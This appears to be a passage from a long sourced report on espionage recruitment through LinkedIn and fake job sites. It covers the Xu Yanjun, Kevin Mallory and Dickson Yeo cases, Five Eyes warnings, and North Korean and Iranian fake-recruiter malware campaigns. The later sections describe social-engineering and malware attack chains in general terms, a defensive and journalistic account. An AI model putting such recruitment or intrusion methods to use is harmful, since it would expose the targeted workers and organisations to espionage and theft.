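Xu phoned two weeks later. He said that "they" had looked at the listing and found it "pretty good stuff", and he checked that Zheng would bring the company computer to Europe. Xu said they did not need to rush because, if they were going to do business together, "this won't be the last time". On March 10, he told Zheng to download more data and said that "anything design related would work".

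Davis's opinion treats the "pretty good stuff" remark as a reference to files that Zheng had already provided. The indictment and Hull's complaint make clear that Xu was talking about the listing, which GE had already stripped of sensitive information. Everything Zheng is known to have given away without permission dates from his trip:

| Date | What Xu's side received | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
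| June 2, 2017 | Zheng's lecture and slides | Zheng |
| June 2, 2017 | Possible access to five GE documents on his laptop | Zheng |
| February 3, 2018 | Two-page document on the fan casing | FBI and GE |
| February 14, 2018 | Edited listing of files on the work laptop | FBI and GE |

### The arrest in Brussels

Xu first planned to collect the laptop in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris. The FBI preferred Belgium, which had agreed to help. Belgium also had an economic espionage law much like the American one, which would make it easier to persuade a Belgian judge to extradite Xu.

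The FBI therefore had Zheng say that he had no time for Amsterdam because work was taking him to Belgium, where his boss, feeling guilty about ruining the team's Easter weekend, was treating everyone to brunch. Xu cursed at the change of plan and said he had no permission to go to Brussels, but he went anyway. FBI staff from the US embassy posed as the GE team at brunch in case the MSS was watching.

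On April 1, 2018, Easter Sunday, the police spotted Xu in central Brussels and then lost him in the crowd. He later returned to the café where he expected to meet Zheng, who never came. Four plainclothes Belgian officers carried Xu and a colleague about 300 yards to police cars.

The police found $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive. They also found a handwritten list of questions about GE's fan blades and many photographs of Zheng and his family. According to WCPO's *People in intelligence like us*, Hull testified that Xu could have used the family photographs to coerce Zheng, who still had relatives in China. This was Hull's inference, and the public accounts describe no threat. The police also seized four phones, but someone remotely wiped one soon after the arrest.

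Belgium extradited Xu on October 9, 2018, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio in *Chinese Intelligence Officer Charged with Economic Espionage Involving Theft of Trade Secrets*.

### Olson's testimony and the part LinkedIn played

The prosecution's last witness was James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA. He explained how intelligence services find, assess and gradually recruit a source, and said that Xu's dealings with Zheng followed this pattern.

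Prosecutors asked Olson whether the MSS used LinkedIn to find targets. He answered "Massively", according to trial testimony published by ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with security clearances. Olson said LinkedIn was "like a candy store" for Chinese intelligence because people post the information its officers want. He mentioned former military officers, high-tech engineers and staff at national laboratories who list their projects and, in many cases, their clearances.

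Later summaries differ on LinkedIn's role in Zheng's case. The indictment mentions only emails, which began by March 2017. But Zheng's testimony, the appeals court's account and an earlier FBI affidavit obtained by WCPO all refer to a LinkedIn message, and WCPO's chronology puts it before the emails. The first contact therefore very probably came through LinkedIn, with most of the later conversation taking place elsewhere.

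It is less certain that the MSS discovered Zheng on LinkedIn. ClearanceJobs reported that Olson told the jury it had, but Olson was testifying as an expert on Chinese methods, and neither the indictment nor the appeals court explains how Xu's office chose Zheng. The MSS may have already known about him and used LinkedIn only to reach him.

Xu's group could also recruit without LinkedIn. Arthur Gau, a Honeywell engineer in Arizona, had spoken at NUAA several times at the invitation of a laboratory head there, so the MSS already had a way to reach him through the university. *The Spy's Diary* (Robertson and Bennett, 2022) recounts that he received an email from an old acquaintance in China in January 2014.

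Xu's lawyers argued that the lectures were ordinary exchanges of knowledge and that cultural differences explained his false names. They objected to parts of Olson's testimony, and the judge told the jury to ignore anything Olson had said about what Xu intended. Davis found the remaining evidence of intent "voluminous". She reasoned that Xu would not have needed a false name or a secret meeting if he had wanted only public information.

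### The sentence and the prisoner swap

On November 5, 2021, the jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison on November 16, 2022.

Xu's sentence depended partly on how much harm he had meant to cause GE. The judge put that harm at about $50 million by assuming that a Chinese competitor would take 1 percent of GE's commercial engine business for one year. Hull told SpyCast that GE valued the information on the laptop at $1.42 billion. Both figures estimate what a successful theft might have cost GE, not losses it suffered.

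The appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in July 2024. It rejected Xu's arguments again in an amended opinion on August 30, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024).

Xu served less than seven years, counting from his arrest. In November 2024, President Biden's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) reduced his sentence to time served, on condition that he leave the United States permanently, stop challenging his conviction, and give up any income from books or films about the case.

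The United States released him in exchange for three Americans held in China: Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung. Fox News reported that Xu and Ji Chaoqun, an agent of his who had joined the US Army, received clemency on November 22. China announced on November 28 that the United States had returned four people (Madhani and Lee, 2024). Xu was among them, according to press reports cited in Radio Free Asia's *Beijing tests bilateral waters with US prisoner exchange* (2024).

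### How investigators caught an approach that began outside GE

Accounts differ on whether GE or the FBI noticed Zheng's trip first. One of WCPO's trial reports credits GE with spotting suspicious activity and alerting the FBI. But Eric Ridder, GE's vice president for cyber security, testified that the FBI had alerted GE, and WRTV, an Indianapolis station, reported the same. Ridder's version is more convincing because he was under oath and in a position to know.

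The FBI and GE both declined to tell WCPO in 2019 how the bureau knew, and SpyCast's host said in 2026 that the FBI still would not discuss exactly how Xu had come to its attention. The host also said that US officials had found Zheng carrying thousands of dollars in cash on his way home. That border check may have started the investigation, but Hull did not say so.

No published account suggests that anyone noticed the LinkedIn message or the emails before Zheng left for China. The invitation reached him outside GE's systems, where corporate monitoring usually detects nothing, and he told nobody at work. Prosecutors announcing the charges in 2018 credited GE's "internal controls" with helping to protect its information. Those controls may have helped investigators later, but they did not stop Zheng from taking five export-controlled documents to Nanjing on his own laptop.

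GE's decision to work with the FBI made the arrest possible. Hull said many companies fire an employee the bureau is worried about and consider the matter closed. If GE had done that in 2017, Xu would have lost one contact and could have carried on with the others.

Gau was one of those others. Xu paid him $5,000 in cash and bought his plane ticket for a university lecture in China in 2017. Gau emailed his slides before the visit and later testified that they contained proprietary material. The FBI learned about him only after Xu's arrest, from a recording on Xu's phone.

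## Chinese recruiters who pay for reports

Xu Yanjun used a paid lecture to gain access to a GE engineer. Other people working for Chinese intelligence have offered Americans money for written reports, usually while posing as headhunters or consultants. The target writes down the information the recruiter wants and sends it.

Two US court cases document this method. In 2018, a jury convicted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, of conspiring to pass classified documents to China, after a trial that produced detailed evidence of what he had handed over. In 2020, Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean whom Chinese intelligence had recruited while he was a doctoral student, admitted working as its agent and described how he recruited others.

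### Kevin Mallory and the headhunter

Mallory served in the US Army and the State Department's security service before becoming a covert CIA officer, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019). He also worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency and several defense contractors, and spoke fluent Mandarin. His Top Secret clearance ended in October 2012, when he left government service.

In 2017, a Chinese headhunter contacted Mallory on LinkedIn and introduced him to someone at a Chinese think tank, according to CyberScoop's *How spies used LinkedIn to hack European defense companies*. The evidence for LinkedIn's role is thinner than later retellings suggest. ClearanceJobs (2018) attributed the LinkedIn story to Mallory and noted that the prosecutors' list of planned trial evidence included no LinkedIn records. Mallory also had a reason to stress that the Chinese side had approached him. Still,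 the story fits the other cases, and the prosecutors' public summaries don't contradict it.

ClearanceJobs called the recruiter Richard Yang, but prosecutors gave the name Michael Yang for the man Mallory met in Shanghai. They were probably two people, as in CyberScoop's account, but one man may have used both names.

Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and again in April 2017 to meet Michael Yang and Yang's boss. Yang said he worked for a think tank, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The FBI had believed since at least 2014 that Chinese intelligence officers used the academy as cover, according to the Justice Department. Mallory quickly concluded that Yang was an intelligence officer but kept dealing with him, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Former CIA Officer of Espionage*.

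Yang gave Mallory a Samsung phone for secret messages. "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid," Mallory wrote to him on May 5. Hong Kong Free Press reported that Mallory was paid $25,000.

A surveillance camera at a FedEx store in Leesburg, Virginia, where Mallory lived, recorded him scanning eight classified documents onto a small memory card. He then had the paper copies shredded. On May 24, he agreed to an FBI interview and let agents examine the phone, where they found messages about classified information he could sell. In one message, he offered to bring Yang the rest of the documents in mid-June.

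The phone held a record of what Mallory sent, which investigators lack in most cases of this kind. FBI analysts found that he had completed every step needed to send at least five classified documents, one of which could identify people who had secretly helped the United States. At least two went through, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, and Mallory and Yang discussed them using the phone. When agents arrested Mallory on June 22, they found the memory card hidden in his house. Two days later, he called his family from jail and asked them to look for it.

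The jury found Mallory guilty on all four counts in June 2018. The judge later threw out the counts of delivering and attempting to deliver defense information because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. The conspiracy conviction stood, and in May 2019 the judge sentenced Mallory to 20 years in prison. In July 2022, a federal appeals court rejected his objection to how the trial court had kept classified evidence from the public, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Mallory* (2022).

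### How Dickson Yeo became a recruiter

The best account of Yeo's work is the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, a six-page list of facts that he and the prosecutors agreed on before he pleaded guilty in July 2020. It is strong evidence of what Yeo did, but some details, including the number of résumés he received, come only from what he told investigators.

Chinese intelligence recruited Yeo with the same technique he later used on Americans. In 2015, while studying for a doctorate in public policy at the National University of Singapore, he went to Beijing to give a talk on Southeast Asian politics. Afterwards, several people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. One asked him to sign a contract with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.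 Yeo refused but kept working for that operative and the others.

The operatives wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt" (gossip). They first asked about Southeast Asia and later about the United States. At one hotel-room meeting, they told Yeo to find out about the US Commerce Department, artificial intelligence and the US-China trade war. Sometimes all his contacts gave him the same assignment, so he guessed that a central office in Beijing was sending out the questions.

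Yeo met one of these contacts about 25 times and another 19 or 20 times, in various Chinese cities. Officials regularly took him out of the airport customs line and admitted him through a separate office. One operative said they did this to conceal his identity.

### The false firm and its 400 résumés

In about 2018, an operative told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs with it on a job-search website. Yeo gave it the same name as a prominent American public and government relations firm, so applicants who looked it up would have found a real business.

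Yeo told investigators that more than 400 people sent him résumés through a single fake employer and that 90 percent of them, or at least 360, were US military or government personnel with security clearances. When he thought a résumé would interest one of the operatives, he passed it on.

Others have repeated these numbers too confidently. The Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison* states the 90 percent as fact, without mentioning that it came from Yeo. According to the plea document, Yeo created one false company, in about 2018, and placed its advertisements on a separate job site, so the résumés did not come from LinkedIn, as later accounts might suggest. *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says Yeo created front companies on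 LinkedIn a decade before the brief.

Even if the count is right, it is a count of applications, and only one of the three recruits whom Yeo and the prosecutors described had answered the advertisement. Yeo found the other two himself on a site described in the plea document as a professional networking website. Lisenbee identifies it as LinkedIn.

### What LinkedIn's suggestions did for him

Yeo searched LinkedIn for people whose job descriptions suggested access to valuable information. After he contacted a few, the site began to suggest more. Such recommendation systems generally suggest people with shared contacts and similar careers, because most users want to meet others in their field. A recruiter who has contacted several defense specialists will therefore see more of them, without anyone at LinkedIn intending it.

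Yeo called the algorithm "relentless". He checked the new suggestions almost every day, and told investigators that it felt almost like an addiction.

Yeo's LinkedIn profile also became more convincing as he used it. Lisenbee describes an Air Force security specialist who corresponded with Yeo for five years and, trying to be helpful, endorsed him in at least eight categories. Anyone in defense who later looked at the profile could see that an Air Force employee had vouched for him.

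### The F-35B worker and two other recruits

The operatives told Yeo to find out whether a potential recruit was unhappy at work, had money problems or had children to support, and whether he and the recruit got along. The three Americans in the plea document, whom prosecutors did not name, all told him about some difficulty of this kind.

One of Yeo's recruits was a civilian with a high-level security clearance who worked with the US Air Force on the F-35B, the version of the F-35 stealth fighter that can land vertically. Yeo contacted him on LinkedIn in about 2015, and the man confided that he was short of money. He wrote a report for Yeo and also told him about the geopolitical implications of Japan's decision to buy the F-35. Yeo wrote up that information and sent it to Chinese intelligence.

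Lisenbee cites this part of the case while discussing how China might acquire American weapons technology, but the information described in the plea document was political. Yeo and the prosecutors did not say that the man revealed anything about how the aircraft works, and they did not give the subject of his written report. China may have hoped to get technical details from him later, but there is no public evidence that it got any.

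Another recruit, an Army officer at the Pentagon, had answered the job advertisement. Yeo met him several times in the United States, and the officer told Yeo his tours in Afghanistan had traumatized him. Yeo said he had clients in Korea and elsewhere in Asia, and he paid the officer at least $2,000 for a report on how the US withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. He sent the money to the bank account of the officer's wife.

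The last was a State Department employee, whom Yeo also found on LinkedIn. He was dissatisfied at work and worried about money, and he wrote a report on a serving member of the US cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000. He told Yeo he was afraid of losing his pension if the department found out, so he evidently knew he was breaking its rules, whoever he thought the client was.

Yeo lived in Washington from about January to July 2019 and went to think tank events to meet more people, including some from defense contractors. The operatives told him not to contact them from the United States, where the government might intercept the messages, and to use a coffee shop if he had to email. One of them gave him a bank card to pay his American contacts.

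An operative then offered Yeo more money if he could turn the Army officer into a permanent source. In November 2019, Yeo flew back to the United States to ask the officer for classified information and to tell him who the client was. Law enforcement stopped Yeo at the airport, questioned him and eventually arrested him, so he never asked the officer. Neither Yeo nor the prosecutors claimed that any of the three recruits had given him classified material.

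### From a first message to a request for secrets

The court cases and the later government warnings describe much the same sequence, though recruiters sometimes skip or reorder the steps.

To spot potential sources, the recruiter searches profiles or posts an advertisement and reads the résumés that come in, as real headhunters do. Lisenbee quotes a message he received on LinkedIn offering $200 to $300 an hour for a phone call with a client who was researching "security solutions". He found it suspicious and may have been right, but legitimate companies that connect investors with specialists send very similar messages.

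In April 2025, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates US efforts against foreign spies, warned that a false recruiter may praise people heavily and call them top candidates. Praise is common in recruitment, and a person who has just lost a job may badly want to hear it. A virtual interview can follow. According to the Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026, the interviewer may ask about government contacts, or ask military applicants where they are based or which ship they serve on.

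The client asks for a harmless paid report, a few pages on trade, the Indo-Pacific region or China's relations with another country. A think tank might commission the same report, and the writer can write it from public sources. The client uses it to test whether the writer will deliver and accept money, and both sides get used to the arrangement.

After a report or two, the recruiter asks for non-public material by saying that the client needs something more exclusive and will pay more for it. A request for "insider" insight sounds normal because consultants do sell experience that outsiders lack. But an official's inside knowledge often belongs to the government, and an engineer's may belong to a company.

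At some point the recruiter moves the conversation to an encrypted app. This takes it off a platform whose staff look for fake accounts and could shut down the recruiter's. Many ordinary business contacts also prefer WhatsApp to LinkedIn messages.

Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) received such an approach after publishing an investigation into China's pressure on its critics abroad. A man who called himself William Harrison wrote on behalf of a firm in Singapore and offered $300 per article, plus "unlimited bonuses", without naming a topic. When he switched to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong phone number and a different, Chinese name, according to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*.

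A second supposed consultant, "Gregory Thompson" of New York, asked the reporters for help with research on the same subject and later sent a link to a document. The link resembled links Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal information from activists and Taiwanese officials. An offer of consulting work can therefore also be the start of a hacking attempt, like the false job offers that carry malware.

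Payments vary widely. Yeo paid about $1,000 to $2,000 for a report. FDD cites a May 2026 New York Times article about a supposed Singaporean business consultant who offered $10,000 to a staff member of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted to know what the committee was doing.

Mallory skipped the harmless stage or passed through it very quickly. He had spent part of his career handling spies, recognized an intelligence officer when he met one, and was sending classified documents within about two months of his first trip. Yeo's recruits moved slowly, and Yeo had planned to tell the Army officer who the client was only after they had known each other for a long time. Some recruiters never reveal the client. According to Canada's version of the Five Eyes bulletin, they may hide their affiliation to preserve the target's "plausible deniability". A recruit who half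 suspects the truth can then go on believing that the client is a company in Seoul.

### When does the recruit break the law?

Writing a harmless report for a recruiter is usually legal for someone outside government. A retired engineer with no clearance who summarizes newspaper articles for a stranger, even one who is a spy, has probably not broken the law.

People still in government face stricter rules. The NCSC reminded US government employees that they must declare all outside work, including freelance jobs, and get permission before starting. Current and former clearance holders must also follow their agency's rules on submitting certain writing for review before sharing it. Guidance from a US Air Force base, which Lisenbee cites, bars airmen from working for a foreign government. Someone who breaks these rules to write a harmless report may lose a job or a clearance even if they committed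 no crime.

The serious legal danger usually begins when the client asks for non-public material. An official who sells confidential information may be taking a bribe, even if none of it is classified. An engineer at a defense contractor may be disclosing trade secrets or export-controlled data. If the material is classified, the writer can face charges under the Espionage Act, which prosecutors used against Mallory. Moving to an encrypted app is legal, but it can look like concealment in court.

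Lisenbee warns that airmen who work for a foreign government, knowingly or not, could face treason charges. Prosecutors did not charge Mallory with treason even though he knowingly sent China secret documents.

A recruiter can break the law long before anyone hands over a secret. Yeo pleaded guilty to acting in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, and that crime does not require any secret to be handed over. This partly explains why he was sentenced to 14 months and Mallory to 20 years.

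Like the GE engineer, a recruit may have broken an employer's rule before the client asks for anything confidential. The State Department employee feared for his pension, and going to a security officer would have meant confessing. His case shows how breaking a rule can keep someone involved with a recruiter who has made no threats.

### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

The NCSC issued its April 2025 warning while the Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce. It singled out China and told current and former officials to be suspicious of remote jobs with unusually high pay, recruiters in a hurry, and hiring that took weeks instead of the months usual in government.

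In a report that CNN reviewed that year, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service described a similar scheme, in which a foreign intelligence officer told an asset to set up a company profile on LinkedIn, advertise a job and pursue federal employees who had marked themselves as "open to work". CNN's account does not name the officer's country. Lybrand mentioned the report the following year in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*, when the FBI acted against supposed consulting firms.

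Britain's security service, MI5, warned members of Parliament in November 2025 that Chinese spies were approaching them on LinkedIn. New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, had raised the problem publicly in 2024, according to its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*.

On June 3, 2026, the two services issued *Safeguarding Our Secrets* with the FBI and their Australian and Canadian counterparts. The agencies called such a joint notice unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, 'Five Eyes' Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026). They attributed the campaign to China's military intelligence services, whereas the NCSC had referred only to foreign intelligence entities, "particularly those in China".

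The agencies said the recruiters claim to be based outside China and advertise for foreign policy or defense analysts on LinkedIn, Indeed and the freelance site Upwork. They pay a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, through services such as PayPal and Wise or in cryptocurrency. The money often comes from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, the agencies were concerned that recruiters, who used to write to targets on LinkedIn, now increasingly post job advertisements, thousands of them, and wait for targets to apply. Someone who has found a job advertisement is likely to be less suspicious than someone who gets a message from a stranger. The method has grown, but it is not entirely new, since Yeo used it in about 2018.

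The recruiters also want information that isn't secret. Guidance from MI5's protective security arm, quoted in The Record, lists a person's insights and contacts among the useful "pieces of the jigsaw". This would explain why the operatives paid for Yeo's reports on subjects that newspapers covered every day.

The bulletin is a warning and contains little evidence. The agencies said they had identified people who did this kind of work and that some had faced prosecution or lost jobs or clearances, but they gave no names or numbers. Their description closely matches what Yeo admitted, but the match is weaker confirmation than it seems because the FBI helped investigate Yeo and already knew his methods when it worked on the bulletin.

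### The 13 seized websites

On June 10, a week after the bulletin, the FBI seized 13 web domains belonging to supposed consulting firms and foundations, including Centrik Global Consulting, GeoIndopacific and Gulf Peace Foundation. The Justice Department said the people behind them had been creating such sites since November 2023. They advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on Upwork and several smaller hiring platforms, and openly sought current or former US government and military employees.

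The operators asked recruits to sign contracts and confidentiality agreements, which made the firms look professional and may also have discouraged recruits from telling anyone about the work. The operators allegedly used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs for their staff, and pressed recruits for "exclusive" or "insider" information.

One carelessly made site used the names of characters from the film comedy *Anchorman*, including Ron Burgundy. A web search would have exposed it, but the operators still found recruits. The FBI's affidavit lists seven people recruited through the websites, according to Lybrand. The recruiters asked for papers on US relations with China, on Iran, and on the war between Israel and the Palestinians.

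It is unclear whether any of the seven supplied classified information. The government has also been more cautious than the headlines about who was in charge. According to Lybrand, the FBI believes that the operators, all of them overseas, acted for the Chinese government "wittingly or unwittingly". They may have been freelancers who, like Yeo's recruits, did not know who their client was. FDD's brief goes further than the FBI, calling them intelligence operatives and their intermediaries. The operators denied that any foreign government was involved.

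The seized sites closely resemble what the Five Eyes agencies had described a week earlier. SecurityWeek's *FBI Seizes 13 Websites That Officials Say Were Used by China* places the seizures within a broader effort. But the Justice Department attributed the sites to suspected Chinese agents without specifying military intelligence, so the similarity does not prove that the same service was responsible.

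The department alleged a conspiracy to commit bribery, identity theft and money laundering. The FBI needed to show a judge only probable cause to get a seizure warrant. The department did not mention any arrests in its announcement, and a trial looks unlikely while the operators remain abroad.

Losing 13 websites probably did not hinder the recruiters much. FDD notes that a Russian operation rebuilt its false news sites within 24 hours after US authorities seized their domains in 2024. A consulting firm that exists only as a web page would be just as easy to replace under a new name. But the seizures gave the public a list of names to check, and the FBI put notices on the sites for anyone still following a link from an old job advertisement.

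### How many people have spies approached?

Governments have published some large numbers, but each counts something different:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Disguised approaches by foreign spies to people in Britain | MI5, via the UK government |
| More than 10,000 | Germans in defense and government approached in 2017 | German domestic intelligence, via Lisenbee |
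| Over 400 | Résumés sent to Yeo's false company | Yeo, in the plea document |
| 7 | People recruited through the 13 websites | FBI affidavit, via Lybrand |

The British figure covers all foreign intelligence services, not only China's. It counts approaches on professional networking sites, so one person who received three messages may be counted three times. MI5 did not say how many people replied, took money or revealed anything, so the figure is not an estimate of how many spies China has recruited. MI5's head, Ken McCallum, gave the number to promote an app that helps people check unknown contacts.

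The true number of approaches could be higher than MI5's count, because many people delete such messages without telling anyone, or lower, because others report real headhunters by mistake. MI5 presumably has ways to recognize a foreign spy's account that it cannot discuss, so outsiders cannot check its count.

The small numbers are incomplete too. The affidavit had to support the seizure of 13 websites, so it didn't need to list everyone who had worked for them. Yeo recruited "multiple" Americans, and the plea document describes three as examples. The rows cover different countries and years, so they shouldn't be compared to get a success rate. But they suggest that recruiters contact a great many people to get a few useful ones, which makes sense when a message costs almost nothing to send.

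### China's denials and LinkedIn's response

China's foreign ministry told The Record that the allegations in the June 2026 bulletin were "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander". It called the Five Eyes the world's largest intelligence network and said their spying was the real threat to peaceful countries. The Chinese embassy in London also rejected the claims, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Spies Using LinkedIn, Job Sites to Recruit Western Workers* (2026).

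China's published replies do not address the details of any case. The Five Eyes countries do spy on China, but that does not make the allegations false. A general denial carries little weight against Yeo's admissions and the messages on Mallory's phone. It deserves somewhat more weight in the case of the 13 websites, because no court has tested the evidence and the FBI acknowledges that the operators may not have known whom they were working for.

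In response to the bulletin, LinkedIn said its policies forbid fake accounts and false identities. "We remain focused on detecting state-sponsored abuse," it told TechCrunch. In 2020, its head of trust and safety, Paul Rockwell, told CyberScoop that the company looked for such accounts without waiting for governments to ask, and also used information from government agencies.

Removing fake accounts helps against invented recruiters with generated faces. It would have done less to stop Yeo, a real person with a real academic background and genuine LinkedIn endorsements from an Air Force employee. He deceived people about whom he worked for, which his profile did not show.

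## Fake job offers that deliver malware

Unlike the recruiters working for Chinese intelligence, who wanted reports, North Korean and Iranian hackers pose as recruiters to get the target to open a file that installs malware. If the target opens it on a computer connected to the employer's systems, the hackers can then enter the corporate network.

Security companies can often describe these attacks in technical detail because they examine the malware on victims' computers, but they can rarely tell what the hackers took.

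### The false recruiters of 2019

From September to December 2019, hackers posing as recruiters used LinkedIn to message employees of aerospace and military companies in Europe and the Middle East. ESET, a Slovak security company, discovered the attacks late that year and investigated them with two of the targeted European companies. *Operation In(ter)ception*, by ESET researchers Breitenbacher and Osis (2020), reconstructs the attacks.

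The hackers created a separate LinkedIn profile for each company they attacked. One posed as a human resources manager at Collins Aerospace, a large US aerospace and defense supplier, and another as a human resources representative of General Dynamics, a US defense contractor. According to CyberScoop, the false recruiters flattered their targets, calling them "elites" and saying a place was waiting for them. Jean-Ian Boutin, ESET's head of threat research, said the hackers wrote to many employees in different divisions of both targeted companies. They probably did not need to reach any particular engineer, since one person opening the file would give them access.

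Once a target was interested, the hackers sent a file that supposedly described the job, either through LinkedIn or as a OneDrive link from an email address in the false recruiter's name. Their English was poor, and CyberScoop reported that they were more comfortable sending files by email than making conversation. When some targets had trouble opening the file, the hackers worked hard to help them.

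The file was a password-protected archive containing a Windows shortcut. Opening the shortcut displayed a PDF that appeared to list salaries for the advertised jobs, roughly what the target expected to see. In the background, the shortcut also created a folder with a harmless-looking name, such as "NVIDIA", and put a renamed copy of a Windows administration tool in it. It then scheduled that tool to run a script from a remote server at regular intervals. This gave the hackers lasting access to the computer, mostly using software already built into Windows. Afterwards, they deleted the LinkedIn profiles.

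The script downloaded the hackers' own malware, which let them control the computer remotely. They used it to get a list of employees and administrator accounts from the company's central directory, then tried one password after another on the administrator accounts. They signed later versions of the malware with a certificate issued to a real software company in Pennsylvania, which made it look legitimate. When they moved to another computer, they deleted their files from the previous one.

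The hackers packed data into archives and used a modified Dropbox program to send it out. ESET's *Aerospace and military companies in the crosshairs of cyberspies* (2020) says the investigation did not reveal which files the hackers were after, but ESET inferred from the targets' job titles that the hackers wanted technical and business information. CyberScoop reported that ESET's researchers were not sure what files, "if any", the hackers had stolen. The break-ins are well established, and Reuters reported that the hackers compromised the systems of at least two defense and aerospace companies in Central Europe.

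The hackers also tried to make money. In one victim's mailbox, they found a conversation with a customer about an unpaid invoice. They emailed the customer from a domain that matched the victim's except for its ending, and asked for payment to a different bank account. The customer asked about the amount, but the hackers ignored the questions and kept pressing for payment. The customer finally wrote to the victim's real address, and the victim reported the incident.

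In 2020, ESET found no strong evidence of who was responsible, but several hints pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group that works for the North Korean government. The hackers chose targets similar to those of Lazarus and used similar methods to hide their code from analysts. One version of their malware also carried a program from a toolset that ESET attributes to Lazarus. The Hacker News (2025) listed Operation In(ter)ception among several sets of attacks that overlap with Operation Dream Job, a long-running North Korean campaign built on false job offers. North Korea is therefore the most likely culprit.

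### Why targets keep the offer to themselves

Reporting a strange job offer to the security team is more embarrassing for an engineer than forwarding a strange work email, because the engineer would have to admit to considering the offer. Boutin told CyberScoop that most people are unlikely to tell their employer about suspicious behavior connected to a competitor's offer that interested them. By posing as Collins Aerospace and General Dynamics, the hackers used the rivalry between companies to keep their targets quiet.

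Recruitment also makes unusual requests seem normal. Job applicants expect to hear from strangers, open attachments, take tests and keep the process private. They may also expect the recruiter to disappear, so when the LinkedIn profiles vanished in 2019, a target could have assumed the company had hired someone else.

A fake job offer also gives hackers more time than the fake Google alerts that Russian hackers sent to defense workers. Those alerts worked only if the target reacted before thinking. A fake recruiter can talk to a target for days, answer questions and send another file if the first one fails.

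### European drone makers

The hackers behind Operation Dream Job used much the same method for nearly three years, according to ESET researcher Peter Kálnai. The Record reported that ESET traced ScoringMathTea, one of the campaign's main pieces of malware, back to October 2022, when hackers sent fake Airbus job offers to organizations in Portugal and Germany. ESET later found the malware at companies in India, Poland, Britain and Italy.

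In October 2025, ESET reported attacks on three more companies in the European defense sector: a metal engineering company in Southeastern Europe, and an aircraft parts manufacturer and a defense company in Central Europe. In a typical Dream Job attack, the hackers send the target a job description and a PDF reader to open it with. They have altered the reader so that it installs malware. At the three companies, the main malware was ScoringMathTea, which gives its operators full control of a computer.

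In all three cases, ESET found a component whose programmers had named it "DroneEXEHijackingLoader.dll", which suggests that the hackers were interested in drones. ESET also found that one of the companies helped produce at least two drone models in use in Ukraine, according to TechRadar's *North Korean hackers target European defense firms with dream job scam*. Kálnai thought the hackers were likely "at least partially" trying to steal drone designs and manufacturing know-how.

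ESET did not show that the hackers succeeded. *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* describes theft only as the "suspected primary goal". ESET attributed the attacks to Lazarus with high confidence but was less sure how the hackers got in. Its technical report says the attacks "likely" began with social engineering (deceiving people into helping an attacker), while its press statement says "almost certainly". ESET therefore inferred the job offers in these three cases at least partly from the group's usual methods.

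### The PDF viewer of 2026

On August 11, 2026, Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, reported a new wave of Dream Job attacks on defense organizations in Europe, India and Brazil. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, said the targets included organizations in France and Germany.

The hackers advertised fake jobs at Lockheed Martin and Enveil, a real privacy technology company. The advertisements got past Google's filters, and the hackers' fake websites appeared at the top of search results, according to TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google*. An applicant who searched for the company's website to check an offer could therefore have ended up on the hackers' site.

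In one version of the attack, the target downloaded a PDF viewer called SecurityPDF from a site imitating Enveil's. According to SC Media, the viewer searched every PDF it opened for a hidden marker. When it found the marker in the hackers' job description, it loaded malware called Troy, hidden in the same document, directly into the computer's memory and ran it. Splitting the attack between two files probably made it harder to detect, because the viewer would behave normally with other PDFs and the job description should have been harmless in an ordinary reader.

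The hackers also exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The flaw let them take full control of a computer on which they could already run malware, and hide their activity from security software. Microsoft released a fix on August 11, and the US government's cybersecurity agency urged federal agencies to install it within two weeks, according to SecurityWeek. Unknown flaws like this lose much of their value once others discover them, so Lazarus's use of one here suggests that it considered these targets important.

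TechRadar reported that the hackers broke into one Western European organization and used it to send spearphishing messages to others that had reason to trust it. Troy can copy files from a computer, but TechRadar's report does not mention any specific stolen documents.

### Iranian recruiters

Iranian hackers have used the same pretext so often that some researchers refer to an "Iranian Dream Job". The best-documented group is one that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, calls UNC1549. *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins that Mandiant had investigated since mid-2024 at aerospace, aviation and defense organizations.

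UNC1549 got in mainly by sending emails about job opportunities that led to malware and by using stolen logins from the target's suppliers. Defense companies often let suppliers use a virtual desktop, a remote computer with limited access to the company's systems. The hackers logged in as the supplier and then broke out of those limits. El-Banna and colleagues note that this helps hackers get around a large contractor's defenses, since its suppliers may be less well protected.

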